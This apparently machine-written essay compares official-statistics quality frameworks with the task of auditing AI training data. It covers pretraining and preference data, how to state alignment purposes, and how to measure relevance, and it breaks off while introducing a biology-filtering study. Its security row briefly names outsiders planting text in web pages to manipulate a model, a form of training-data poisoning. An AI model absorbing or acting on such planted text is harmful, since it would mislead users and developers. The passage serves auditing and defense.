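# Official statistics quality frameworks as a model for auditing AI training data

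## Quality in official statistics and the data that train AI models

Official statistics are the figures that governments publish on population, prices, work, health and the environment. In most countries, a national statistical office leads this work, using surveys, censuses and records that ministries keep for their own purposes, such as tax returns. Budgets and investments depend on these figures, so statisticians have developed a careful method for judging them. They define separate aspects of quality, called quality dimensions, assess a data product on each one, and publish the results.

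Like a statistician assessing official statistics, an auditor of an AI model's training data must judge whether the data are fit for their purpose, which here is to make the model behave as its developers intend. The models behind today's chatbots learn first from enormous collections of text, and then from smaller sets of examples that people or other models have written and rated. Auditors have no method of their own with a comparable history, so the statisticians' method is an obvious one to try to borrow.

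### Why accuracy was not enough

Statisticians used to judge quality mostly by accuracy, meaning how close an estimate comes to the true value, even though an accurate figure can still be useless. In *A Framework for Data Quality* (2020), the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, which brings together statisticians from across the US government, acknowledges that its earlier work concentrated on errors in sample surveys.

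In air travel statistics, timeliness can conflict with accuracy. US airlines normally take a month to report how many passengers they carried, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics takes another month to process the reports and resolve inconsistencies. When the COVID-19 pandemic arrived in 2020, two-month-old counts were little help to people deciding what to do next. The bureau began to publish preliminary estimates from the biggest airlines, which report faster than small ones, and then turned to daily counts of people passing through airport security. Those counts measure passenger numbers less accurately because they include airline and airport staff, but using them was sensible because timeliness mattered too. The Bureau of Economic Analysis deals with the same conflict by publishing several estimates of gross domestic product for the same period, each later and more accurate than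 the one before.

Statistical offices also began to rely more on data that others had collected for other purposes. The older literature on survey error covers only some of the problems with such data. By 2008 the US Census Bureau had defined quality as "fitness for use" and listed accuracy as one of six dimensions, alongside relevance, timeliness, accessibility, interpretability and transparency. According to the United Nations' 2019 manual on quality assurance, statistical agencies had come to agree over the previous 20 years that no single measure of quality exists.

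How much each dimension of quality matters depends on how the data will be used. Fitness for purpose is the degree to which data meet the needs of a stated use. Parker, Mirel and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating data quality for blended data using a data quality framework*, give the example of the US housing department's records on the households it assists. Researchers can use these records fairly easily to find out whether a survey participant ever received federal housing assistance. Analysing housing transactions with them is harder, because the department collected them to run its programmes, not for research. The records are the same in both cases, so their quality can be judged only for a stated use.

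Data producers cannot foresee every use of their data, so the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology wants them to describe the data well enough for outsiders to judge whether they suit a new purpose. It also notes that higher-impact uses require higher quality.

### Three frameworks

Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* dates from 2005 and has 16 principles, grouped under institutional environment, statistical processes and statistical output. The principles have 84 indicators, according to Lithuania's State Data Agency in *Celebrating 20 years of the European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), and these are specific enough for a reviewer to check. European statistical offices undergo peer review against the Code. They last revised it in 2017. At an anniversary event in November 2025, Eurostat's director-general, Mariana Kotzeva, mentioned an "upcoming revision", and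 a panel discussed how the Code might take account of artificial intelligence.

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the United Nations National Quality Assurance Framework (*UN NQAF*) in March 2019, replacing a template from 2012. The framework has 19 principles on four levels: the statistical system, the institutional environment, processes and outputs. Countries may adopt it, adapt it or keep their own framework. Five of its six output principles match the European ones. They require published statistics to meet users' needs, to be accurate and reliable, to come out promptly and on schedule, to be easy to find and understand, and to be consistent enough to compare with other figures. The sixth covers metadata, the information that describes the data.

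The US framework of 2020 is the most useful of the three for auditing an existing dataset, because the committee wrote it for all kinds of data, including data not collected for statistical purposes. It groups 11 dimensions under three domains. Utility is whether the data serve their users, objectivity is whether they are accurate and unbiased, and integrity is whether the producer has kept to scientific standards and protected the data from interference. For each dimension, the producer identifies threats to quality, looks for ways to reduce them, and reports those that remain. The committee designed the framework for statistical use and decision-making, and whether it can also be applied to data that train a model is open to argument.

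The definitions below follow the committee's. Most of the examples come from the three US health datasets that Parker and colleagues assessed with the framework: air-quality data, readings from wrist-worn activity monitors, and a health survey linked to housing records.

| Domain | Dimension | Meaning | Statistical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Relevance | The data meet the present and likely future needs of their users. | Pollution readings for a whole area are a poor substitute when a researcher needs each person's exposure. |
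| Utility | Accessibility | Users can easily obtain the data and documentation in a form they understand. | Researchers can analyse the linked health and housing records only through a secure data centre. |
| Utility | Timeliness | Little time passes between an event and the availability of data about it. | The linked records ended in 2018 for the survey and 2019 for housing, so they were no use for research on COVID-19. |
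| Utility | Punctuality | The producer releases the data on the planned date. | The activity-monitor file, over a terabyte even when compressed, came out significantly late. |
| Utility | Granularity | The data are detailed enough by time, place or group. | In a yearly average of travel, the holiday rush disappears. |
| Objectivity | Accuracy and reliability | Estimates come close to the true value, and repeated measurements under similar conditions agree. | The race that people report for themselves in a survey may be more accurate than the entry on their death certificate. |
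| Objectivity | Coherence | Definitions and methods stay consistent, so that users can compare the data with other data and over time. | Related studies of air quality may reach different conclusions because researchers modelled the pollution differently. |
| Integrity | Scientific integrity | Producers follow scientific standards, free from improper political influence. | The head of the statistical office, and not a minister, decides on methods and release dates. |
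| Integrity | Credibility | Users trust the data because of the producer's qualifications and record. | Economists accept a new price index partly because the office's earlier ones held up. |
| Integrity | Computer and physical security | Producers protect the data from unauthorised access and alteration. | Only named staff can change a survey file between collection and release. |
| Integrity | Confidentiality | Producers do not disclose information to people who have no right to it. | An extreme pollution reading can give away where a survey participant lives, even after the office has deleted the location. |

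Accuracy is by far the largest of these. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology lists seven threats to it, and two of them, coverage error and measurement error, will matter a lot in any audit of text. Coverage error occurs when the list statisticians draw their cases from does not match the population they want to describe. Measurement error is the gap between the recorded value and the true one. The other threats come from sampling, missing answers, and linking, harmonising and modelling data from several sources.

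The frameworks define "reliability" differently. The United Nations uses it to mean that a preliminary figure turns out close to the later, revised one, while the US committee means that a second measurement under similar conditions gives the same result. The US committee's definition is the one that applies to training data, where two people may well label the same example differently.

Parker and colleagues also applied the framework to three datasets. For each one, a working group considered every dimension, read the documentation and consulted a subject expert. It rated a dimension high if the documentation was good and revealed few threats, and low if the documentation was incomplete or the threats had no remedy. Even with only two grades, some of the ratings were subjective. No dimension was the most important for all three datasets. Fine geographical detail mattered most for some research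 on air pollution, while access was the main obstacle for users of the housing records. Three datasets are a small sample, and the researchers picked them partly because enough information about them existed. No second group repeated the ratings, so it remains unknown how far two sets of assessors would agree. An auditor of training data should expect at least as much trouble, since good documentation will often be missing.

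### Where provenance fits

Provenance is the record of where data came from, on what terms, and what was done to them afterwards. It is not one of the 11 US dimensions, though it seems the natural place to start with training data. The committee covers most of it under accessibility, reasoning that documentation affects the user's experience of the data more than their production. It places unauthorised changes to a file under computer and physical security.

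The other two frameworks have no principle of that name either. The UN framework covers the subject mainly under managing metadata, and partly under transparency, appropriate statistical procedures (which include documenting each process) and methodological soundness (which includes the choice of sources). The European Code covers the publication of sources and methods under impartiality and objectivity, agreements with the holders of administrative records under statistical procedures, and metadata under accessibility and clarity.

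Material on provenance is probably scattered across the frameworks because a statistical office that designs its own survey already knows where the answers came from. It loses that advantage when it uses data collected by others. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed a supplement for such cases, the United Nations' *Module for Quality Assurance when using Administrative and Other Data Sources* (2025), whose scope includes social media and data from internet companies. It warns that statistical agencies generally have "no control or influence over the data production process". Quality assurance for these data often begins with an evaluation of the source, usually in close cooperation with the data holder. An auditor who groups this material under provenance is therefore only slightly reorganizing what the frameworks already contain.

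### From a web crawl to an assistant

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and the data differ so much between stages that an audit has to treat each stage separately. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and made an assistant from it, InstructGPT, two years later. Both models are old now, but they are a convenient case because OpenAI's papers describe their data in some detail.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. OpenAI started with about 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation gathers automatically. OpenAI's researchers trained a filter to favour pages that resembled text they already considered good and removed near-duplicate documents, leaving 570 gigabytes. They added two collections of books, English Wikipedia, and more web pages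 chosen through links that people had shared.

The developers did not use these sources in proportion to their size. The filtered crawl made up about 82 percent of the available text but only 60 percent of the text used in training, while they trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times over. A statistician would recognise this as weighting. Survey weights usually make a sample match a known population, but these weights reflected the developers' view of which sources were better.

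The resulting model could continue almost any text but could not dependably follow an instruction. Given a question, it might answer or produce more questions of the same sort, since either can follow a question on a web page.

Fine-tuning addresses this with a much smaller set of examples. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the model to imitate those answers, using a set of roughly 13,000 prompts. The next stage of fine-tuning used preference data, in which people judge which of several answers is better. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons (9 × 8 ÷ 2), so a modest number of prompts yields many judgements. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these preferences, then adjusted the assistant so that its answers scored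 well with the second model.

The effect was large relative to the amount of data. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. An auditor who divided their time by volume of text would therefore spend very little of it on the examples that made the model an assistant.

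Developers have since added other stages, such as training on problems whose answers a computer can check. They also often use models for the writing and ranking that contractors did for InstructGPT. An annotator is a person or model that labels, rates or ranks training examples.

The stages also differ in how much the developer controls. Nobody wrote the pages in Common Crawl to train a model, and in that respect they resemble the borrowed sources in the UN supplement. Preference data are closer to a survey, because the developer picks the annotators, writes their instructions and decides which answers they compare. An auditor can reasonably expect the developer to explain each of these choices. For the crawl, the developer can explain the filter and the weights, but knows little about who wrote the pages or why.

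### What alignment means for an auditor

In AI research, alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, or in keeping with their values. Deciding which people the model should be aligned with is difficult. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with broader human values.

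An auditor needs an alignment purpose, which is a testable statement of the behaviour or values that the training data should produce or prevent in the model. For example, when a user asks for the dose of a medicine and the model has no sound basis for an answer, it should say so rather than make up a figure. "The model should be helpful and honest" is too vague to judge data against, just as "informing the public" would be too vague for a statistical office.

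Suppose a developer offers a large collection of answers from an online forum for pharmacists. It might work well for teaching a model medical vocabulary, but it would probably work badly for the purpose just stated, because people who don't know the answer to a forum question seldom post to say so. The collection would contain thousands of confident replies and hardly any admissions of ignorance, so it would fail on relevance even if every dose in it were correct.

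## Can a framework built for statistics judge training data?

An auditor could quickly reject the pharmacists' forum because there was already a purpose to judge it against. Reister (2023) argues in *Assuring quality in the new data ecosystem* that quality frameworks for official statistics do not apply directly to data in general, because most data come without such a purpose. The paper draws on the work behind the UN's quality manual, so the objection comes from within official statistics.

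### Why data are not statistics

Reister starts from a distinction in the UN manual. Statistics are numbers about a group of cases, such as an unemployment rate, and data are the material from which a statistical process produces them. A statistical office determines who needs a statistic, and what for, while it designs the process, so a reviewer can later check whether the result meets those needs. Data have no such fixed set of users. A phone company's location records might help a city plan a bus route, a shop choose a site, or a statistician count commuters, and each needs something different from the records. Statisticians know some of the users but not all, so they cannot weigh their needs against one another.

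Some of the frameworks' requirements also lose their meaning when applied to training data. Statistical offices study how much their early figures change when revised. If revisions have usually changed first estimates of quarterly growth by 0.2 percentage points, readers know how much to trust the next estimate. Reister points out that many data are created only once, so it is unclear what a revision study of them would be. Web crawls have the same problem, because next year's crawl will contain different pages and newer versions of some old ones, but it will not be a corrected version of this year's.

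Confidentiality is a different problem. Under the UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, agencies may use the individual records they collect only for statistical purposes. National data strategies have almost the opposite aim. They try to get data used as widely as possible while preventing misuse, and the details about individuals are often what make the data valuable.

The objection applies more strongly to some training data than to others. Pretraining data have a very wide range of uses, because they have to help the model answer whatever users may later ask. Preference data are much closer to a statistic in this respect, because the developer commissioned them to shape particular behaviour and can say what that behaviour is.

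### Stating the use first

The US framework bears most directly on this question, because the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology wrote it for all kinds of data and expects producers to describe their data for users they cannot foresee. But training a chatbot is not obviously one of the statistical or decision-making uses that the committee had in mind. It is arguably a statistical use, because training estimates a model's parameters from data. Still, developers want those parameters for the behaviour they produce, and nobody publishes them as facts about a population.

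An alignment purpose avoids much of this difficulty. In the pharmacists' example, the purpose is that the model should admit when it has no sound basis for giving a dose. The share of such questions on which the model makes up a figure describes a group of cases, so it is a statistic in the UN's sense. Once the developer has named this statistic, the data have a stated use and an auditor can judge them against it. However, each purpose needs its own judgement of relevance, so a developer with 50 alignment purposes needs 50 judgements.

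*The Five Facets of Data Quality Assessment* (Mohammed, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2024) divided what an assessor has to look at into the data, their source, the system that stores them, the task, and the people involved. It then rated how much each one matters for four qualities that the EU's AI Act mentions for data. Relevance depended strongly on the task and the people. Accuracy, completeness and representativeness hardly depended on either, which suggests that an auditor could measure them once and reuse the results.

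That is probably too hopeful for text. The researchers settled the ratings by discussion, deliberately favoured measures that a computer can take without human judgement, and concentrated on structured data such as tables. An auditor can't judge whether a collection of text is representative without first deciding what it should represent, which depends on its purpose. Checking accuracy requires reference data, and *On the Meaningfulness of "Big Data Quality"* (Firmani, Mecella and colleagues, 2015) notes that large unstructured sources often have none. Even a reusable measurement may need different pass marks for different purposes. A 3 percent error rate might be harmless in text that teaches medical vocabulary but unacceptable in text that teaches doses.

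Statistical offices have long assessed data that others collected, and Reister suggests that this work could be a basis for judging data in general, provided that the people who hold and use the data take part. Reister also advises statistical offices against taking on responsibility for a country's data as a whole. In 2020, the British government published a quality framework for data outside official statistics, partly to support its ambitions in AI.

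### Treating a corpus as borrowed data

A British guide to administrative data, *Framework structure*, divides quality assessment into two phases. Input quality is how well the incoming data suit the analyst's purpose, and output quality is how well the resulting statistics meet users' needs. For an AI developer, the training data are the input and the model's behaviour is the output. An auditor who keeps the two apart can use the statisticians' tools for source data without treating web pages as published statistics.

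The most detailed of these tools began at Statistics Netherlands. Ossen, Daas and Tennekes (2011), in *Overall Assessment of the Quality of Administrative Data Sources*, describe a scheme with three levels, which the assessor works through in a strict order:

1. **Source.** Who holds the data, and why do they keep them? Is there a legal basis for using them? What happens if deliveries stop?
2. **Metadata.** Are the definitions clear, and do they match the office's own? What has the holder already checked or altered?
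3. **Data.** What do the records themselves look like?

A checklist covers the source and metadata levels. It takes about two hours on average to fill in, and the assessor does not need to open the data. The assessor should resolve any serious problems before going further, and an unsolvable problem with the source probably rules the data out. This order would suit training data well, because there is little point in spending weeks sampling a forum's posts if the developer has no right to use them.

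In a European project called BLUE-ETS, the statistical offices of the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Italy developed 28 indicators for the data level: four for technical checks, nine for accuracy, six for completeness, five related to time, and four for how easily an office can combine the data with its own. Di Bella, Cerroni and Galiè (2014) describe how Italy's statistical office worked within the project on a Quality Report Card, a standard form that can accompany any administrative dataset.

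Many of the indicators have an obvious counterpart in text. Redundancy in a register means that the same person or firm appears more than once, and a crawl may likewise contain the same page thousands of times. The scheme also separates errors by who made them, which helps whoever has to fix them. A pharmacist who types the wrong dose into a forum post makes a reporting error. If the pharmacist wrote "2.5 mg" but the software that converted the page to plain text dropped the decimal point, that is a processing error, and the developer can correct it across the whole collection.

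Other indicators assume that data has a natural unit, which text lacks. In a population register the unit is the person, who often has a number that identifies them in other registers. But a thousand forum posts by 20 pharmacists could count as a thousand cases or as 20, and an auditor who picks the larger number will overestimate how much independent evidence the collection holds.

In 2014 a task team at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe suggested a framework for big data with the same three levels of source, metadata and data. Bitoulas and Reis have since used it to assess information about businesses taken from Wikipedia. They looked at the environment that produces the data, how complex the data are, how complete the metadata are, how easily the data link to other sources, and how selective they are. Of the assessments mentioned here, this one comes closest to auditing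 a pretraining corpus, since developers also train models on Wikipedia. But Bitoulas and Reis were interested in information about businesses, and an encyclopedia could provide that very well while containing almost nothing that would teach a model to admit ignorance.

The UN's 2025 supplement consolidates this kind of work into ten critical requirements and a checklist. An assessor completes the checklist separately for each source and for a specific statistic, such as the homicide rate. GPT-3 has five sources of text, so the same method would require five assessments for each alignment purpose. The requirements include general information about how the provider generates the data, an assessment of the risks of depending on that provider, and usually a cooperation agreement. But the UN acknowledges that some requirements do not apply when an office collects public data directly from the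 web, because the office may have no relationship with whoever holds the data. This is a serious loss for an auditor of training data, who cannot question the millions of people who own the pages in a crawl.

Statisticians disagree about whether new kinds of data call for new principles. Reister reports that De Broe and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the principles of the European Code can stay as they are, and that anything new about big data fits in at the level below them. Statistics Netherlands, in *New Quality Criteria for Integrating New Data and Methods in Statistics*, likewise sees no paradigm shift. This is convincing for an office that uses new data to publish the same sort of figures as before, but it settles less for an AI developer. Principles such as relevance and accuracy are so broad that almost any requirement fits under one of them, so keeping them is easy, and nearly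 all of the work lies in deciding what to measure under each.

### Quality schemes for machine learning

Statistical offices also train models, for instance to assign occupation codes to survey respondents' job descriptions. In 2022, Yung and colleagues published the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms, which has five dimensions: accuracy, timeliness, cost-effectiveness, explainability (how far a person can understand why a model gives its output) and reproducibility. In *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, Schenk and Kern (2024) add robustness, which includes how well a model performs when conditions change after training. They also argue that fairness should be a separate dimension.

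Fairness has many competing definitions, and a model can rarely satisfy several at once. Schenk and Kern concentrate on whether error rates differ between groups. Their reason, which bears directly on Reister's objection, is that an office cannot know which principles of justice the later users of its data will hold, but it can report how often the data are wrong and for which groups. An auditor of training data could do the same without knowing every use of the model.

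Schenk and Kern also warn against a misleading way of reporting accuracy, and the warning applies to any developer who uses a model to label training data. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 forum replies, of which 900 are well-founded answers and 100 are guesses. It labels 890 of the well-founded answers correctly but only 20 of the guesses, so its labels are nearly useless for a purpose that depends on spotting guesses. Its accuracy is still 91 percent (910 out of 1,000), but labelling every reply well founded would score 90 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, is about 59 percent ((98.9 + 20) ÷ 2), compared with 50 percent for labelling every reply the same way.

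The Total Machine Learning Error model is the scheme closest to an audit of training data. In *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024) adapted it from total survey error, survey researchers' list of everything that can go wrong between the definition of a question and the final estimate. Both models separate errors in what the data record about each case (measurement) from errors in which cases get into the data (representation). Puts and colleagues object to calling a training set the "ground truth", since both the labels and the descriptions of the cases contain measurement errors.

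An example borrowed from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming explains representation. A factory machine makes bolts and packs them in boxes of 100. Anyone can find out how many bolts in one box are defective by counting them, but however carefully they count, they can't learn how many defective bolts the machine tends to make, because the box is only a sample of what it produces. Official statistics mostly answer questions about the box, while training a model is more like asking about the machine, because the model has to deal with cases that nobody has seen yet.

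The framework distinguishes the process that generated the training examples from the process that will generate the cases people use the model on. The more these processes differ, the worse the results. Developers commonly test a model on examples held back from the same collection, which cannot reveal the difference because both sets came from the same process. A model trained on pharmacists' posts might do well on other pharmacists' posts and badly on a worried parent's questions.

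One limit of the scheme is that it covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a right answer. Preference data roughly fit this description. Pretraining data fit it only in an odd sense, because the "right answer" is whatever word comes next on the page. If the page gives an invented dose, that dose counts as the right answer. An auditor who applied the measurement line literally could therefore find hardly any error in a corpus full of false claims. The scheme also assumes that true values exist. The safe dose of a medicine has a true value, but there is perhaps none for which of two polite refusals is better. Schenk and Kern's definition of accuracy helps a little, because it allows for closeness to what was intended where truth is not an adequate concept. Puts and colleagues concede that translating survey errors into machine learning is hard and that their scheme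 may have gaps.

Statistical offices that rely on machine learning models still need firmer conventions for documenting training data, disclosing which steps an algorithm performs, validating results, expressing uncertainty, and keeping old versions so that others can reproduce a figure. Documentation and version control would be just as useful to someone auditing a chatbot's training data.

All of this work is about producing statistics, not alignment. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025), from Statistics Spain, comes closest to an AI developer's point of view. It proposes that statistical offices choose which data to collect with the quality of the trained models in mind, rather than the quality of the final statistics. But its models are used for tasks such as predicting a firm's turnover,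 where the best model is the most accurate one.

Data collected for alignment often needs to differ from what people usually write. A perfectly representative sample of pharmacists' forum replies, for example, would teach a model to sound as confident as the pharmacists do. A developer who wants the model to admit ignorance more often may need to collect far more such admissions than any forum contains. A statistician would call that sample biased, but it would be better data for this purpose.

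### What carries over

The table below sorts the dimensions by how well they apply to training data. "Carries over" means an auditor can use the statistical idea almost unchanged, "needs change" means the question still makes sense but needs a different standard or measure, and "fails" means the idea has no useful counterpart. Two of the meanings that the three schemes give to reliability have separate rows. Coverage also has its own row, although the US committee treats it as part of accuracy. Reproducibility and fairness come from the machine-learning schemes. The verdicts are judgements about the data alone, which cannot show everything that training will do to a model.

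| Dimension | Meaning in statistics | Meaning for training data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The figures meet the needs of their users. | The examples teach the behaviour in the alignment purpose. | Needs change: each purpose requires its own judgement. |
| Accuracy | Estimates come close to the true value. | Labels match the facts or the developer's stated intention, and claims in the text are true where truth matters. | Needs change: web text seldom comes with anything to check it against. |
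| Coverage | The list of cases matches the target population. | The data include the situations the model will face. | Needs change: the developer may want a mix that differs from what people usually write. |
| Reliability (agreement) | A second measurement gives the same result. | Two annotators give an example the same label. | Carries over for labelled data. |
| Reliability (revisions) | Early figures stay close to later ones. | None: a new crawl does not correct an old one. | Fails. |
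| Coherence | Definitions stay the same across sources and over time. | Annotators follow the same instructions in every batch, and sources do not teach conflicting behaviour. | Needs change: web pages share no definitions. |
| Timeliness | Figures appear soon after the events they describe. | The text is recent enough for what the model must know. | Needs change: the acceptable age depends on the subject. |
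| Punctuality | The office publishes on the announced date. | None: the quality of a corpus does not depend on a release calendar. | Fails. |
| Granularity | Users can break figures down by time, place or group. | An auditor can break the data down by source, language, date or topic. | Carries over. |
| Accessibility | Users can obtain the figures and their documentation. | An auditor can search the data and read how the developer processed them. | Needs change: the public may have no access. |
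| Scientific integrity | The office chooses its methods free from political pressure. | Commercial interests do not decide what the developer measures or reports. | Needs change: the developer has a stake in the result. |
| Credibility | Users trust the office because of its record. | An auditor has reason to trust each source. | Needs change: most authors of web text are unknown. |
| Security | Only authorised staff can alter the files. | Nobody has planted text to manipulate the model. | Needs change: outsiders can alter a page before the developer collects it. |
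| Confidentiality | The office does not reveal individual records. | The model does not reveal personal details from its training data. | Needs change: publishing only totals, the usual protection, is not an option. |
| Reproducibility | The same data and methods give the same result. | The developer can rebuild the dataset from its sources and recorded steps. | Carries over, if the developer has kept copies of the sources. |
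| Fairness | Error rates do not differ much between groups. | Filters and labels are not wrong more often for some groups' writing. | Carries over. |

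## Stating the alignment purpose and testing relevance

An auditor has to judge relevance separately for each purpose, so the developer must state the purpose precisely before the audit can begin. Statistical offices have the same problem with their users, who seldom define the figures they want precisely enough to measure.

### From a user's need to a specification

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes a model of statistical production that many offices follow. UNECE's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025) has eight phases. In the first, the office establishes what its users need. A national version, the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model (GSBPM)* (2024), divides this phase into steps such as investigating the need, confirming it with users, setting objectives for the output, identifying concepts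 and checking which data already exist.

In *Specify the data needs*, the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) says the office should find out what data users need, when and how they need it, and above all why. The office should also confirm with users that the proposed figures would meet their needs. In the design phase, IHSN has the office specify the population of interest and the sampling frame, the list from which it will draw its cases.

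Suppose a ministry asks whether young people are finding work. The statistics office might choose unemployment as the concept, meaning that someone has no job, is looking for one and could start soon. The population might be residents aged 15 to 24, the unit might be a person rather than a household, and the reference period might be one particular week. Of 1,000 such people, say 400 have jobs, 60 are unemployed, and 540 are neither, mostly because they are studying. The unemployment rate leaves out the 540, so it is 13 percent (60 ÷ 460). Unemployed people make up 6 percent of the full 1,000, and people without a job make up 60 percent. All three figures are accurate, and the right one depends on why the ministry asked.

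### Three alignment purposes

A developer may start with a purpose that is just as loose, such as "the model should be safe with biology". This could mean that the model does not know how to make a dangerous virus, in which case the developer would remove text on the subject from the pretraining data. It could also mean that the model knows but declines to say, in which case the developer would add examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data.

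The elements that define a statistic can also define an alignment purpose. The table uses them to define three purposes that need very different data, and lists the statistic that would show whether a model meets each one.

| Element | Lack hazardous biological knowledge | Reflect a public's values | Follow written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon | Agreement between the model's answers and the public's preferences | Compliance with the principles |
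| Population | Questions on the hazardous topics, in any wording | Adults in one country, and the contested questions they might ask | Requests to which at least one principle applies |
| Unit | One question | One person's judgement of a set of answers | One answer |
| Reference period | From release onwards, including after outsiders retrain the model | The year in which people gave their judgements | As long as this version of the principles is in force |
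| Statistic | Share of correct answers, compared with guessing | Share of judgements that favour the model's answer | Share of answers that breach a principle |

Filling in the table requires some awkward decisions. If 60 percent of a public prefer one answer on a contested question and 40 percent prefer another, a model that always gives the majority's answer never agrees with the minority. The developer has to decide whether that counts as reflecting the public's values.

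Written principles give an auditor a stated target, but annotators work from instructions that may differ from the published text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, but outsiders do not know how the company applies it when collecting data. An auditor therefore needs the annotators' instructions as well as the principles.

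The same document can help with one purpose and harm another. In the transcript of a public meeting about a planned virus laboratory, for example, residents might argue over jobs, safety and trust in scientists, while a virologist explains in detail how the staff would handle the viruses. The transcript is excellent material for a model that should reflect the residents' values, but the virologist's explanation could be harmful if the model should lack hazardous knowledge. If the written principles are about protecting users' privacy, the transcript is probably useless.

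Official statistics have no close equivalent of a harmful document in this sense, because readers of a yearbook can skip any table they don't need. Training uses all the text in the dataset, so an auditor has to ask whether each kind of text moves the model towards the purpose or away from it.

Real preference data show the same conflict. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. In the LMArena votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, an answer that complied with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. Although the LMArena votes are good evidence of what the site's visitors like, they are bad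 data for training a model on the principle that it should refuse dangerous requests.

### Measuring relevance

Nobody can read a whole training set, so researchers usually draw up a list of topics or values, train a classifier to sort the data into them, and check a sample of its labels by hand. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) provided an early example for preference data in *Value Imprint*. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for work on human values and condensed what they found into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF. On 200 items that all five labelled independently, their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

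They trained a small language model as a classifier on these labels and ran it over three datasets: HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Human reviewers checked 500 results and found the label correct in 84 percent of them. The table shows the classifier's results for three of the seven values, with HH-RLHF split into the answers annotators chose and those they rejected.

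| Value | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 78.17% | 66.56% | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 5.67% | 26.45% | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 0.04% | 0.17% | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Obi and colleagues concluded that the datasets lean heavily towards providing information and contain little about justice or well-being. This is useful for understanding the datasets' subject matter, but it reveals little about preferences. Preference training teaches a model the difference between chosen and rejected answers, yet the last two columns show almost identical profiles for both. The classifier seems to have detected mostly the topic of each conversation, which both answers share. In one item labelled as civility and tolerance, the chosen answer mocked women.

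The hand check also provides little evidence about the rare values. A random sample of 500 items from HH-RLHF would contain about nine on justice and rights (1.76 percent of 500), too few to measure an error rate. An auditor who cares about a rare category should draw extra items from it, as survey statisticians do with small groups. The classifier was also noticeably worse on two categories, empathy and well-being, so its figures for those are less reliable.

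The choice of categories matters as much as the classifier. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, found 3,307 distinct values in the model's answers. Many concerned knowledge and reasoning, such as "logical coherence", which established lists of human values rarely include. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) sorted a different dataset by the ten values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Psychologists agreed with 95 percent of the labels they checked, but approving a model's label is an easier test than choosing one independently. Neither list suits every audit. If the training data is meant to teach a model to admit ignorance about medicines, the auditor needs a category for admissions of ignorance, which a general list of human values may not have.

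Movva and colleagues looked at how the two answers in each pair differ, without using fixed categories. They trained a small neural network to describe each difference using a few of 32 features, and had a language model put the features into words, such as "refuses user's request". They could then estimate how much each feature affected the annotators' choice while holding the length of the answers constant. These features captured about two thirds of what a much less transparent model could predict about people's choices. However, the method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is correct, and the researchers left out questions with objectively right answers. For example, it could show that annotators like confident answers about medicines, but not whether the doses in those answers are safe.

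Comparing the answers also shows which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers to a question about marriage take a secular view, votes cannot show whether people would prefer a traditional one. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed much more in content. An auditor can make this check before the developer pays for any votes.

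Methods that take less work can serve as a first look. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the reasons annotators gave for their choices in the HelpSteer 2 dataset and in responses to PRISM's survey about what people want from AI. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 percent of the HelpSteer 2 records and 11.5 percent of PRISM's, and words related to tone appeared in 3.6 and 25.5 percent, respectively. Some of this gap probably comes from the questions, since someone explaining why one answer beat another has little reason to bring up fairness. The cause hardly matters to an auditor, because HelpSteer 2 contains little about fairness either way.

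An auditor could test a developer's written principles by comparing them with principles derived from the preference data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) presents a method for extracting a short list of principles from such data. If a principle appears only on the developer's list, it may have had little influence on the annotators, though the method could also have missed it.

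### Filtering out hazardous biology

A relevance score is only a prediction of how a document will affect a model. Testing it requires training models on different data, which is expensive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for the first purpose in the table in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and varied how much biology they filtered out.

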